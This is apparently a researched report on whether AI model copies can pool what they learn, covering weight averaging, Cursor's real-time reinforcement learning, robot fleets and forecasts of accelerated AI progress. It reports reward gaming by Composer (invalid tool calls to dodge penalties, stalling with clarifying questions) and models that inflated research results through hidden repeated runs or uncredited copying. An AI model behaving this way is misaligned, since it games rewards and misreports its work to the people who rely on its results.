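All these runs used the same total compute, and each processed about 3.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A single worker went through all of them, while 128 workers went through only about 28 million each. The table therefore shows how much quality is lost when 128 copies divide up a fixed amount of learning and communicate once every 30 steps instead of at every step. It doesn't measure what 128 copies gain when each brings new experience.

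The drop in quality is large. At a loss of 3.355, the model typically gives the correct next token 62 per cent of the probability the ordinary model gives it. Averaging less often did less harm than adding workers. With eight workers, averaging every 240 steps instead of every 30 raised DiLoCo's loss by 0.058, while going from 8 workers to 128 raised it by 0.405.

Horoi and colleagues' improved version, IsoLoCo, adds momentum to Iso-C, the merging method that gives every direction of the combined update the same strength. TIES and DARE brought no improvement here, and TSV-Merge made the loss much worse. Iso-C may work better here than on the public models that Hitit and colleagues merged, because the workers have the same goal and train separately only briefly.

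Horoi and colleagues also tested the two halves of Iso-C separately, using eight workers. When they only weakened the strong directions, the loss was 2.894, almost as good as the full method's 2.889. When they only strengthened the weak directions, it was 2.931. So most of the benefit comes from stopping a few directions from dominating the average.

In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) found that most of the damage from using more workers appears even when they average after every step, so copies drifting apart between averages can't be the main cause. With averaging at every step, the loss of the 178-million-weight model rose from 2.880 with ordinary training to 3.157 with 64 workers.

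The cause seems to be AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. With plain gradient steps, the workers would get the same result whether they averaged before or after each step. But AdamW divides each weight's step by an estimate of how large its gradients usually are. Averaging 64 of these rescaled steps gives a different result from averaging the gradients first and rescaling once. Each worker's gradients are also noisy, because it sees only a small part of the data at each step.

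Belilovsky and colleagues found that AdamW concentrates this noise in particularly harmful directions. With 64 workers, the loss curved 460 to 730 times as sharply along the noisiest direction as along a random one. With SPlus, an optimizer that spreads noise more evenly, the ratio was 1.5. The same combination of variation and curvature determines A in the merging law.

The final loss depended heavily on the optimizer. For a model with 512 million weights and 96 workers, averaging gave a loss 12 per cent higher than ordinary training when both used AdamW, but only about 2 per cent higher when both used SPlus. SPlus isn't the best optimizer for ordinary training, and the gap was about 4 per cent against the best one in the study. Even so, much of the deterioration in the table above comes from the training recipe and is not inherent to averaging.

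### Larger models lose less

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of up to 10 billion weights, again with the same amount of data for both. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was.

| Model size (weights) | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
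| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty for splitting training among eight workers fell by more than two thirds as the model grew from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights. With two workers, the penalty disappeared. DiLoCo with a single worker also beat ordinary training, because of its momentum step, so the two-worker result doesn't show that two copies learned more from the same data than one. At 10 billion weights, one worker and two reached the same loss.

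It is less clear whether the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow. With four workers, it rose slightly, from 0.18 per cent at 4 billion weights to 0.29 per cent at 10 billion. Charles and colleagues set up these two largest runs using predictions from smaller models instead of tuning them directly, which might explain the increase. They didn't test large models with dozens of workers, the setting in which small models lose the most.

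Developers accept some loss of quality because DiLoCo needs so little communication. Charles and colleagues simulated the training of a 405-billion-weight model to estimate how fast the link between sites must be to keep the chips computing half the time. They found that ordinary training needs 126.5 gigabits a second, while DiLoCo needs 2 gigabits a second if it averages every 100 steps.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reduced the bandwidth requirement further. In this method, workers exchange one part of the model at a time, keep training while the updates travel, and send only four bits for each weight. Quality stayed about the same with roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth.

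### The largest runs so far

Google DeepMind has used a later version to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have been. The workers no longer wait for one another, so one can fail and rejoin later without stopping the rest. In tests with the company's Gemma 4 models, this method gave an average benchmark accuracy of 64.1 per cent, compared with 64.4 for ordinary training.

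In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report a larger run over the public internet, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In March 2026 they described it as the largest collaborative run of its kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during training. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, put the number of participants at around 20, each with eight high-end chips.

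Because strangers supplied the updates, software tested a sample of them by measuring the model's loss on a little data before and after applying each one. It also checked whether an update helped more on the data assigned to the participant who sent it than on other data. If it didn't, the participant might have copied someone else's work.

For most of the run, Covenant-72B used no outer momentum and a step size of 1, so each round added the average of the compressed updates to the shared weights. The participants averaged their updates every 30 steps and trained for more than 110,000 steps, so the final model is the result of over 3,600 merges.

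Each participant compressed its updates by sending only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 weights, using two bits for each change's value and twelve for its position. That is about 0.22 bits per weight, or 2 gigabytes per update instead of 288 at full precision. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* explains that such compression makes each update less accurate, but that participants can compensate by saving what they leave out and adding it to later updates. Training still worked, which is good evidence that an update carries far less new information than the size of a weight file suggests.

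Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size that other developers had each trained in a single data centre. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.5 for LLM360 K2 and 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6, against 82.9 for K2 and 84.3 for LLaMA-2-70B. The other two models had trained on more text, and their data and training recipes also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of averaging. Both are also old models. Clark judged that Covenant-72B was roughly as good as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

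Memory limits how much further this approach can go, because every participant must hold a whole copy of the model. *Orion-100B*, in which the company Macrocosmos announces its own distributed training at the scale of 100 billion weights, estimates that taking part in Covenant-72B cost about $50 an hour. Very few volunteers could afford that. Data centres have far more memory, so the limit matters less for a large company with several sites.

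### Would a thousand copies learn a thousand times as much?

Most of these training experiments held the total amount of learning fixed. A company with a thousand copies at work would be better off, because each copy would bring new experience. Douillard and colleagues ran a small test of this in the original DiLoCo experiments. They gave every worker a full-length training run, so eight workers did eight times as much training as one. The model had 150 million weights and was trained on C4, a large collection of web text.

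| Training after the shared start | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 copy | 16.23 |
| 8 copies, averaging regularly | 15.02 |
| 64 copies, averaging regularly | 14.96 |
| 1 copy, training 8 times as long | 14.72 |

Eight copies achieved 80 per cent of the improvement that a single copy got from the same total amount of training, in an eighth of the time. But going from 8 copies to 64 brought almost no further improvement. The 64 copies together did 64 times as much training as one copy, yet they improved less than a single copy that trained eight times as long as each of them.

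The test probably understates what more copies could do. The 64 workers together processed about 2 trillion tokens, many times more than C4 contains, so they must have trained on the same text repeatedly. A model with 150 million weights may also have had little room left to improve. Larger models with fresh data should benefit from more copies, though even a single model learns less from each additional token.

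Pooling also has to work when copies learn different things, and evidence from DiLoCo suggests it can. Douillard and colleagues sorted C4 into clusters of similar text and gave each of eight workers its own cluster. The final model was about as good as when every worker received a random mixture.

Hinton's thousand students, who each take a different course, are a much harder case. Averaging them equally, just once, would apply what each student learned at a thousandth of its strength. Repeated averaging can offset some of this dilution, because each round builds on what the previous rounds kept. But the largest of these experiments had 128 workers, all learning to predict the same kind of text. None tested whether a thousand copies could learn a thousand different jobs and combine those skills in one model.

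## Do AI systems in use already pool their copies' experience?

Developers already pool the experience of many running instances, mostly by training one model on records of what the instances did. Averaging the weights of separately trained copies is much rarer in products. Phone keyboards use it, and some language model developers do it before release.

### Many attempts, one set of weights

Pooling is most common in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks for rewards. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview from the spring of 2026, describes this process for Composer 2, a model that writes software inside the code editor Cursor. Federico Cassano led the research at Cursor, and Fireworks, Dmytro Dzhulgakov's company, supplied much of the infrastructure.

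The developer starts many instances from the same weights and gives them tasks, such as fixing a bug. One attempt is a whole working session of perhaps 50 turns, in which the instance reads files, runs commands and writes code. The reward at the end might depend on whether the code compiles, or on another model's verdict. Several instances, perhaps 16 or 128, try the same task, so that the trainer can compare good attempts with bad ones. In the simplest version, each attempt pushes on the weights as follows:

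push = (reward − mean reward for this task) × gradient of the attempt's log-probability

The gradient here is the direction of change in the weights that makes an attempt more likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. The mean score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The trainer multiplies each attempt's gradient by this difference, which favors the successes over the failures. If all 16 succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The trainer adds up the results from all the attempts, changes the weights and sends the new version to every instance.

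Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion weights, and the run used four clusters of chips in distant parts of the world. Only one cluster did the training, and it produced a new one-terabyte version every five to fifteen minutes. The others needed each version quickly so that they wouldn't be practising with old weights. The engineers sent only the weights that had changed, so each transfer was about 20 times smaller than the full file. Many weights stay the same between versions, probably because tiny adjustments disappear in rounding. The transfer usually took under a minute, and the machines running the instances paused for about 30 seconds to load the new weights.

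Exact copies did not behave quite identically, though. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals. This matters more in a model like Kimi K2.5, which has 384 specialised parts, called experts, in a layer and uses only eight of them for each token. A difference in the fifth decimal place can change which experts the model uses. The trainer might then adjust an expert that was not used in the attempt, so the engineers had each instance record which experts it used.

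None of this is merging, because the instances' weights change only when a new version arrives, so there are no separately trained copies to average.

### Learning from users

Cursor also trains on what its customers do. It began with Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

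0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25 per cent chance of being accepted. Each round of deploying a version and collecting data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so Tab mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

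Composer's job is much broader. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards, for example by checking whether they kept an edit or complained about it.
3. It computes an update and changes the weights.
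4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

Cursor compared the retrained Composer 1.5 with the earlier version by giving them to different users. With the retrained model, 2.28 per cent more of the agent's edits stayed in the code, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or five-hour cycles behind them, so readers can't work out how fast the model was improving.

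The short cycle keeps the data fresh, which matters because the update formula assumes that the weights being trained produced the behaviour. Older data makes it easier to strengthen a habit past the point where it helps. If the weights match exactly, training on the central record gives the same kind of update as having the instances compute their own gradients and share them, so Cursor can pool their experience tightly without merging anything.

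Live training is a poor way to teach a model from scratch. A user's task gets only one attempt, so there is no group of 16 attempts to compare. The signal is noisy, each training step needs a very large batch of sessions, and chips sit idle while the data comes in. A failed attempt also annoys a customer, whereas in a simulation it only wastes computing time. Cassano said that Cursor first teaches the model to reason and use tools in simulated environments, because nobody would use a bad model long enough to improve it.

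A user's reaction also carries little information. If the reward is either good or bad, it conveys at most one bit about a session that may run to thousands of words. Many such rewards can make a model better at judging when to edit and when to ask, but they teach it the details of one company's software slowly.

Cursor has said it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. These copies would learn independently, and Cursor would have to decide whether to merge them, train a common model on all their records, or leave them separate.

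### Gaming the reward

Composer also learned to get better rewards without doing better work. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from production.

In the first case, the training system discarded any session in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed instruction to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a failure received a negative reward and a discarded session received none. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

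In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The problem was harder to spot because asking is often the right thing to do. Nothing in the reward pushed Composer back towards editing, so without a change the share of responses with edits would have collapsed. Cursor noticed the shift in its monitoring and altered the reward.

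Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, where it just earns the model a higher score. Real users want their work done, so each attempt to game the reward becomes a bug report. This seems right for the broken tool calls. It is less reassuring for the clarifying questions, because each one may look reasonable to the user who receives it, and the pattern shows only in statistics from many sessions. They also claim that a higher reward means a better model, but that holds only if the reward captures what users want, and in both cases it didn't.

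Pooling makes such tricks more consequential. When all users share one set of weights, a behavior that is rewarded in some sessions can appear in everyone's model a few hours later.

It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle still runs. SpaceX bought Cursor, and at the end of November *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product had become Grok Build. Grok 4.5, the first model after the purchase, was released in July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Its training data included trillions of tokens of interactions between programmers and agents, according to Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.5*. This is the same pooling at a slower pace, because the records go into a major release instead of a daily one. Neither that announcement nor Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* mentions real-time training.

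### A fleet of 96 robots

Robots allow a cleaner test of whether adding copies increases learning, because researchers can control how many robots take part and for how long. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) trained two-armed robots of a single type on five tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box. Up to 96 robots shared one model.

The model first learned from human demonstrations and from operators who took over when it went wrong. After that, it learned only from the robots' own attempts, though people still marked each one as a success or failure and reset the table. The system saved recordings of successful attempts in a shared store. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of what the robot had seen and done just before the failure and searched the store for similar moments, which usually came from other robots. The model learned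 to imitate the actions in the successful recordings, and it trained more often on the moments that matched a failure.

The study gave each robot the same collection time whatever the fleet size, and tested the resulting models on two robots that had contributed no data. The table shows the success rate for packing the phone over 120 trials per fleet size. The starting model succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time.

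| Robots in the fleet | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

Small fleets made the model worse than it had been at the start. The study suggests that they recorded too few successes to cover the various ways the robots failed. Above 16 robots, the gains shrink in percentage points, but the failure rate keeps falling, from 13.3 per cent with 16 robots to 1.7 per cent with 96. The last step, from 64 robots to 96, amounts to four trials out of 120 and could be luck, but the improvement from 16 to 96 is too large to be luck. People steering the robots by remote control succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts at the same task.

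The success rate depended as much on how the system used the experience as on how much it had. With 16 robots but no search for relevant successes, the rate was 64.2 per cent, well below the starting model's. The rate also varied with how often the robots received new weights. It was 75.0 per cent with updates every 100 training steps, 86.7 per cent with updates every 500 and 80.0 per cent with updates every 1,500.

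These results show that a larger fleet learns more in a working day, which is what a company with many robots would care about. But larger fleets also had more experience in total, so the results don't show that 96 robots learn more than one robot working 96 times as long. The study trained a separate model for each task, so it didn't test whether robots doing different jobs can pool their skills. The 96-robot run produced 9,834 attempts in a day, and people had to judge the outcomes and reset the robots.

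*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes two earlier systems, SOP and LWD, that also trained a shared model on many robots' attempts but relied more on human interventions. In all three systems, the robots send recordings to a central trainer, as Cursor's users do, and receive new weights.

### Where developers do average weights

Phone keyboards are the established case of averaging what copies of a model learned in use. Google has used this method, called federated averaging, for its Gboard keyboard since 2017. Each phone briefly trains its copy of the word-prediction model on what its owner has typed. In 2019 Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google described a run in which 1.5 million users' phones trained one model on 600 million sentences over five days.

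Here the copies do learn separately, on data that no central trainer sees. But they learn only briefly before Google averages them, and they all learn the same task. The model in that run had 1.4 million weights, and Kimi K2.5 has about 700,000 times as many. The run shows that averaging can work across a very large number of devices, but it is weak evidence on whether agents that have spent months in different jobs could merge.

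Developers of larger models have used merging to produce them. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes averaging, at several stages of fine-tuning, models trained with different data or settings. Google's 2024 report on Gemma 2 describes averaging models from runs with different settings. Both methods resemble the model soups of 2022, since the copies learn much the same thing.

For Command A, released in 2025, the Canadian developer Cohere trained separate expert copies for areas such as code, mathematics and safety, merged them by weighted averaging, and then trained the merged model further. Among published examples, this comes closest to combining specialists, but Cohere chose the data, controlled the training and could test the result before anyone used it. The leading laboratories publish much less about how they build their newest models, so merging may be more common than the published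 examples suggest.

### What the leading laboratories have shipped

In January 2026 the leading laboratories still froze a model's weights when they deployed it, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported. When Claude remembers something about a user, the system is looking up a note it stored in a separate database.

One reason is catastrophic forgetting. New training adjusts the same weights that hold what the model already knows, and can overwrite it. Developers can reduce this by mixing old data with the new, or by training only a LoRA add-on. Neither method enables a model to learn one skill after another on the job. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such a model would also have to gather its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

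Staff at AI labs have been more optimistic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had released a general-purpose model that keeps updating its weights as people use it. The companies could be running slower update cycles like Cursor's without announcing them.

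Several methods for updating a model's weights during use exist as research. Google's Titans attaches a small memory module to a frozen model, and the module changes its own weights when the input is surprising. Google's Nested Learning gives a model some layers that change immediately and slower ones that protect older knowledge. Google demonstrated it on a model called HOPE with at most 1.3 billion weights, and Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, doubted that the method would be enough. NVIDIA has published a technique that keeps training a model on the text it is reading, which S&P Global (2026) described as a possible route to continual learning. If a product used any of these methods, its instances would start to differ from one another during use, and the developer would face the problem of merging them.

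The laboratories have shipped better note-taking. According to heeki's *moving faster than policy*, OpenAI's "dreaming" feature automatically updates what the system has stored about a user, so that useful context carries forward and outdated facts don't. OpenAI cut the computing needed to run it to a fifth of what it had been. Such notes help the instances that serve one person, but they don't pass what that person taught the system to the instances that serve everyone else.

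People disagree about how well notes can replace learning in the weights. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models are getting better at writing notes and finding things in long texts, and that these improvements alone could provide useful continual learning in 2026 and 2027. Another LessWrong post, *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, objects that what a model learns in a conversation is not carried into its weights.

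Composer offers some evidence for both views. It can take in only 200,000 tokens at once, but Cursor trained it to summarise its work and start again from the summary, so it can continue a task for millions of tokens. That is a strong result for notes, although Cursor had to change the weights to make the model good at writing and using them. Cassano also said that some tools are very hard to describe briefly in a prompt, so Cursor trains the model to use them instead. To give every instance that kind of skill, a developer still has to run more training and release new weights.

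## Would pooled learning speed up AI progress?

If many copies of a model could learn on the job and share what they learned, AI would probably improve faster than it does now. Extra copies would help a lot when there are many separate things to discover, but much less when each discovery depends on the one before it.

### Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known case for a large speed-up. He set out its core in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any mental work a person can.) The argument has four premises:

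1. People are useful mainly because they learn on the job. They build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements.
2. Language models can't yet learn this way, but developers will eventually build one that can.
3. Companies will put copies of that model to work in many different jobs at once.
4. Unlike people, the copies can combine what they learn.

One model would then be learning every job in the world. Patel concluded that it might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even if nobody improved its algorithms further and no single copy learned faster than a good human employee.

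In *What fully automated firms will look like*, another essay from 2025, Patel imagined a company run by an AI called "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The AI keeps sending out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbing what they learn from customers and engineering decisions. Patel expected it to use more efficient methods than averaging, such as written summaries or precise edits to the weights. He also assumed that the company would keep all of its copies' tacit knowledge, which is far more than any merging experiment has achieved. He was only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

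In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel called continual learning the main driver of improvement after AGI. He relayed a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that agents might do jobs and bring their experience back to a "hive mind" model, which would learn from all of them by distillation. This version of the argument doesn't require weight averaging.

Patel doesn't expect the second premise to come true soon, or all at once. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as well as a person. In December he predicted that labs would release a first, limited form of continual learning in 2026 and need another 5 to 10 years to reach human level. If he is right, the gains from pooling will also arrive gradually, because the first copies to learn on the job will learn badly.

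Others expect it sooner. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was inclined to bet that it would come before 2032. He also quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and gave even odds that it would come by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expects automated programmers to speed up AI research first, with continual learning as one of the results. Patel finds this order very implausible. He doubts that any number of copies of an automated researcher that lacks a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century.

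### Breadth and depth

A simple calculation shows where extra copies help. Suppose that a useful lesson turns up in one working session in 100,000. An example might be a rare fault in a payroll program. If N instances each work one session, the chance that at least one of them meets the lesson is

chance = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^N

| Instances | Chance that at least one meets the lesson |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
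| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

A single instance working ten sessions a day would take 27 years on average to encounter the lesson. At least one of a million instances would almost certainly encounter it in its first session, while others encountered thousands of other rare lessons. Patel's argument is strongest when it relies on this breadth.

Merging could still lose a lesson that some instances learned. On average, ten of the million instances would encounter this one, and averaging all million updates equally would shrink its effect to about a hundred-thousandth of its strength in a single instance. To keep the lesson, the developer would need to recognize that those ten sessions matter, find them in the logs, and train on them specifically.

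Depth is different. Suppose that a discovery takes 50 experiments, each of which lasts a day and depends on the result of the last. One instance needs 50 days, and so do a million. A rule called Amdahl's law covers work that is only partly sequential:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Here s is the share of the work that has to happen in order. If s is 10 per cent, even an unlimited number of instances can make the work at most ten times faster. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls this a hard upper bound and argues that many practical problems, including some kinds of decision making, are inherently sequential.

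Much research lies in between, because many instances can search for the next step at once. Suppose again that there are 50 steps, but that each instance has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the next step in a session, and that all instances receive any discovery before the next session starts. A single instance needs about 50,000 sessions. A thousand instances need about 79 rounds of sessions, and a million need 50. Going from one instance to a thousand therefore makes the work more than 600 times faster, while going from a thousand to a million makes it only 1.6 times faster.

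### How long is the tail?

Patel has a similar doubt about breadth. He expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a lot from their work and the next thousand to learn less, and he questions whether the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suspects the gains will follow a power law in the number of instances. If the number of distinct lessons grew as the square root of the number of instances, for example, a million instances would find about 32 times as many lessons as a thousand but cost a thousand times as much to run.

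The value of those extra lessons depends on the job. A consultant who meets an odd case can usually ask a colleague, but a self-driving car has to deal with one immediately. Rare cases may matter especially in research. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described most research ideas as mediocre and a few as very influential, in which case even the millionth attempt might be worth making. But two others thought that AI could easily produce ideas and that the bottleneck was telling good ones from bad. Extra instances make that problem worse by adding more ideas to check.

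The calculation above also assumes that the instances encounter different problems. This holds in ordinary jobs, because no two companies have quite the same payroll problems. It is harder to achieve in research, because identical instances working on one problem tend to have the same ideas. In an Epoch AI report, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell suggested that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than 100 copies of Einstein would have. He expects fine-tuning and continual learning to eventually make teams of AIs more varied than human teams. But merging makes the copies alike again, so a developer might do better to let some of its research copies stay different.

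### Would notes or retraining be enough?

Patel's first premise implies that text notes can't replace learning in the weights. He compares using notes to teaching the saxophone by having a student play once, make a mistake and leave. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, then reads notes on what went wrong and tries to play. No notes would make a beginner play well at the first attempt. Patel has also seen the coding tool Claude Code undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

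Mowshowitz thinks much of this is a failure to use the tools well. Developers can help a model in ways that aren't available to a person learning the saxophone. They can give it hundreds of thousands of words of context, let it look up far more, and have it write programs that do what it can't do directly. They can also put the reason for an improvement in a code comment, where the model will find it before it changes anything.

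The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also regards continual learning as mainly a problem of building better systems around the model. He doesn't think AI has to learn the way people do. Few people have ever put all the relevant context of their job into a form a model can read. Lambert expects that models with enough of this context, good search and better reasoning will eventually seem to learn continually, even if their weights stay fixed.

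Lambert's approach could pool much of what copies learn in office work, though notes suit facts better than skills. It also gets harder as the number of instances grows, because a million instances can write far more notes than any one can read, so something has to choose which notes each instance sees.

Another view is that laboratories can get most of the benefit by regularly retraining a model on its copies' logs. Kokotajlo expects continual learning to begin this way, with models fine-tuned every week and later every day on new data, including more and more from real jobs. Cursor's five-hour cycle was already faster, but it covered only one kind of work.

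Logs help only if they contain something the model didn't already know. A model trained on an unfiltered sample of its own outputs should learn nothing on average, because each output appears in the sample about as often as the model already predicts. New information has to come from outside, such as from a customer's correction or a failed test. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks reinforcement learning on such feedback could resemble how people learn on the job. He says current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but are improving at both.

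How often the developer retrains has little effect on breadth. With monthly retraining, the other copies get the lesson about the payroll fault a few weeks later. But the delays add up when each discovery depends on the one before. Suppose each of the million instances in the 50-step example works 200 sessions a month. If they share every finding before the next session, they finish in about a week. If they share only at the end of each month, the luckiest instance finds about five steps a month, and the work takes about ten months.

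### Compute and slow feedback

Even a perfect learning method might take too much computation to run everywhere. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 calculations in a lifetime, while the largest AI training runs would soon use 10^27, over 3,000 times as many. If AI could learn as much as people do from each example, with about as much computation, existing chips would be enough for vastly superhuman systems. He infers that early continual learning will probably need either more examples than people do or more computation for each one. In the second case, a shortage of chips could slow a wide rollout of learning copies.

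Separately trained copies also cost more to run, because they can't share one loaded set of weights. Patel estimated in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) that a model like DeepSeek V3 must process more than 2,400 requests at once to use its chips efficiently. One person with a private, fully retrained copy might get less than a hundredth of the normal output from the same hardware. Large companies can send a private copy enough requests, but everyone else has a strong reason to share weights or keep the differences in a small LoRA add-on.

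It can also take a long time to find out whether a decision was right. Patel pointed out in 2025 that an AI doing a two-hour computer task has to finish before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which slows down training. Mowshowitz replied that most such tasks, including tax returns, break down into short steps that a person or another AI can check. His reply is convincing for tax returns but less so for a drug trial or a business strategy, where each step can look sensible and the result can still be bad, and where running more instances of the AI doesn't bring the result any sooner.

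Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Its productivity won't double in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team today. The engineers have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times, before the factory produces more robots. A good simulator would let them run many of the tests at once, but somebody has to build it first.

### Can current models make deep discoveries?

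Kokotajlo's argument, unlike Patel's, requires AI to invent better algorithms. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that describes it.

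Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Even this small improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training and still failed to match it, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one. Astra scored highest, by partly rebuilding the human method without acknowledging it.

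Both of the original models also exaggerated what they had done. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the result. Sol's report left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

Pooling would make this kind of error more serious. Suppose many instances each test a useless idea once and report a score with normally distributed noise. The best of a thousand scores will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. A system that adopts the best result its copies report will therefore adopt larger flukes as the number of copies grows, unless it repeats the experiment first.

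The test covers one invention. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, and the evaluation group METR reached a similar view in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Public contests to train a small network as fast as possible also show models getting better at this. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones in a contest called the nanoGPT speedrun. One deep improvement was Muon, an optimizer that people developed in 2024, which cut training time by 21 per cent. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest on small pictures, in which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly shallow changes, such as shortening the training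 schedule. Fable improved on a better starting solution that the other two had been unable to build on.

Many copies of a model are well suited to finding shallow improvements, because each copy can try a different setting. But adding copies won't produce a deep improvement unless at least one of them can come up with the idea.

### Growth models that count copies

Economists and forecasters have tried to estimate how much many AI researchers would speed up research. Their models usually assume that the rate of progress rises with research effort raised to a power λ, and falls as ideas get harder to find. (This λ is unrelated to the one used in merging.) *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at 3/4, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and a thousand times as many researchers make it about 180 times as fast. If the number of effective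 researchers grows fivefold every year, the model gives more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress in a decade.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes a scenario in which better software increases the effective computing power for AI development a millionfold. The AI workforce grows from 30,000 copies that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people to 30 million superhuman researchers that think 120 times as fast as people. Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by Greenblatt to convert computing power into copies, and they call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

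Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that models of this kind let enough weak researchers replace any strong one. They imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates efficiency, which is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. More copies count as efficiency. People have to do the remaining tasks, which limits how much research unlimited copies could produce:

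maximum research = research by people alone × (1 − share AI can do)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

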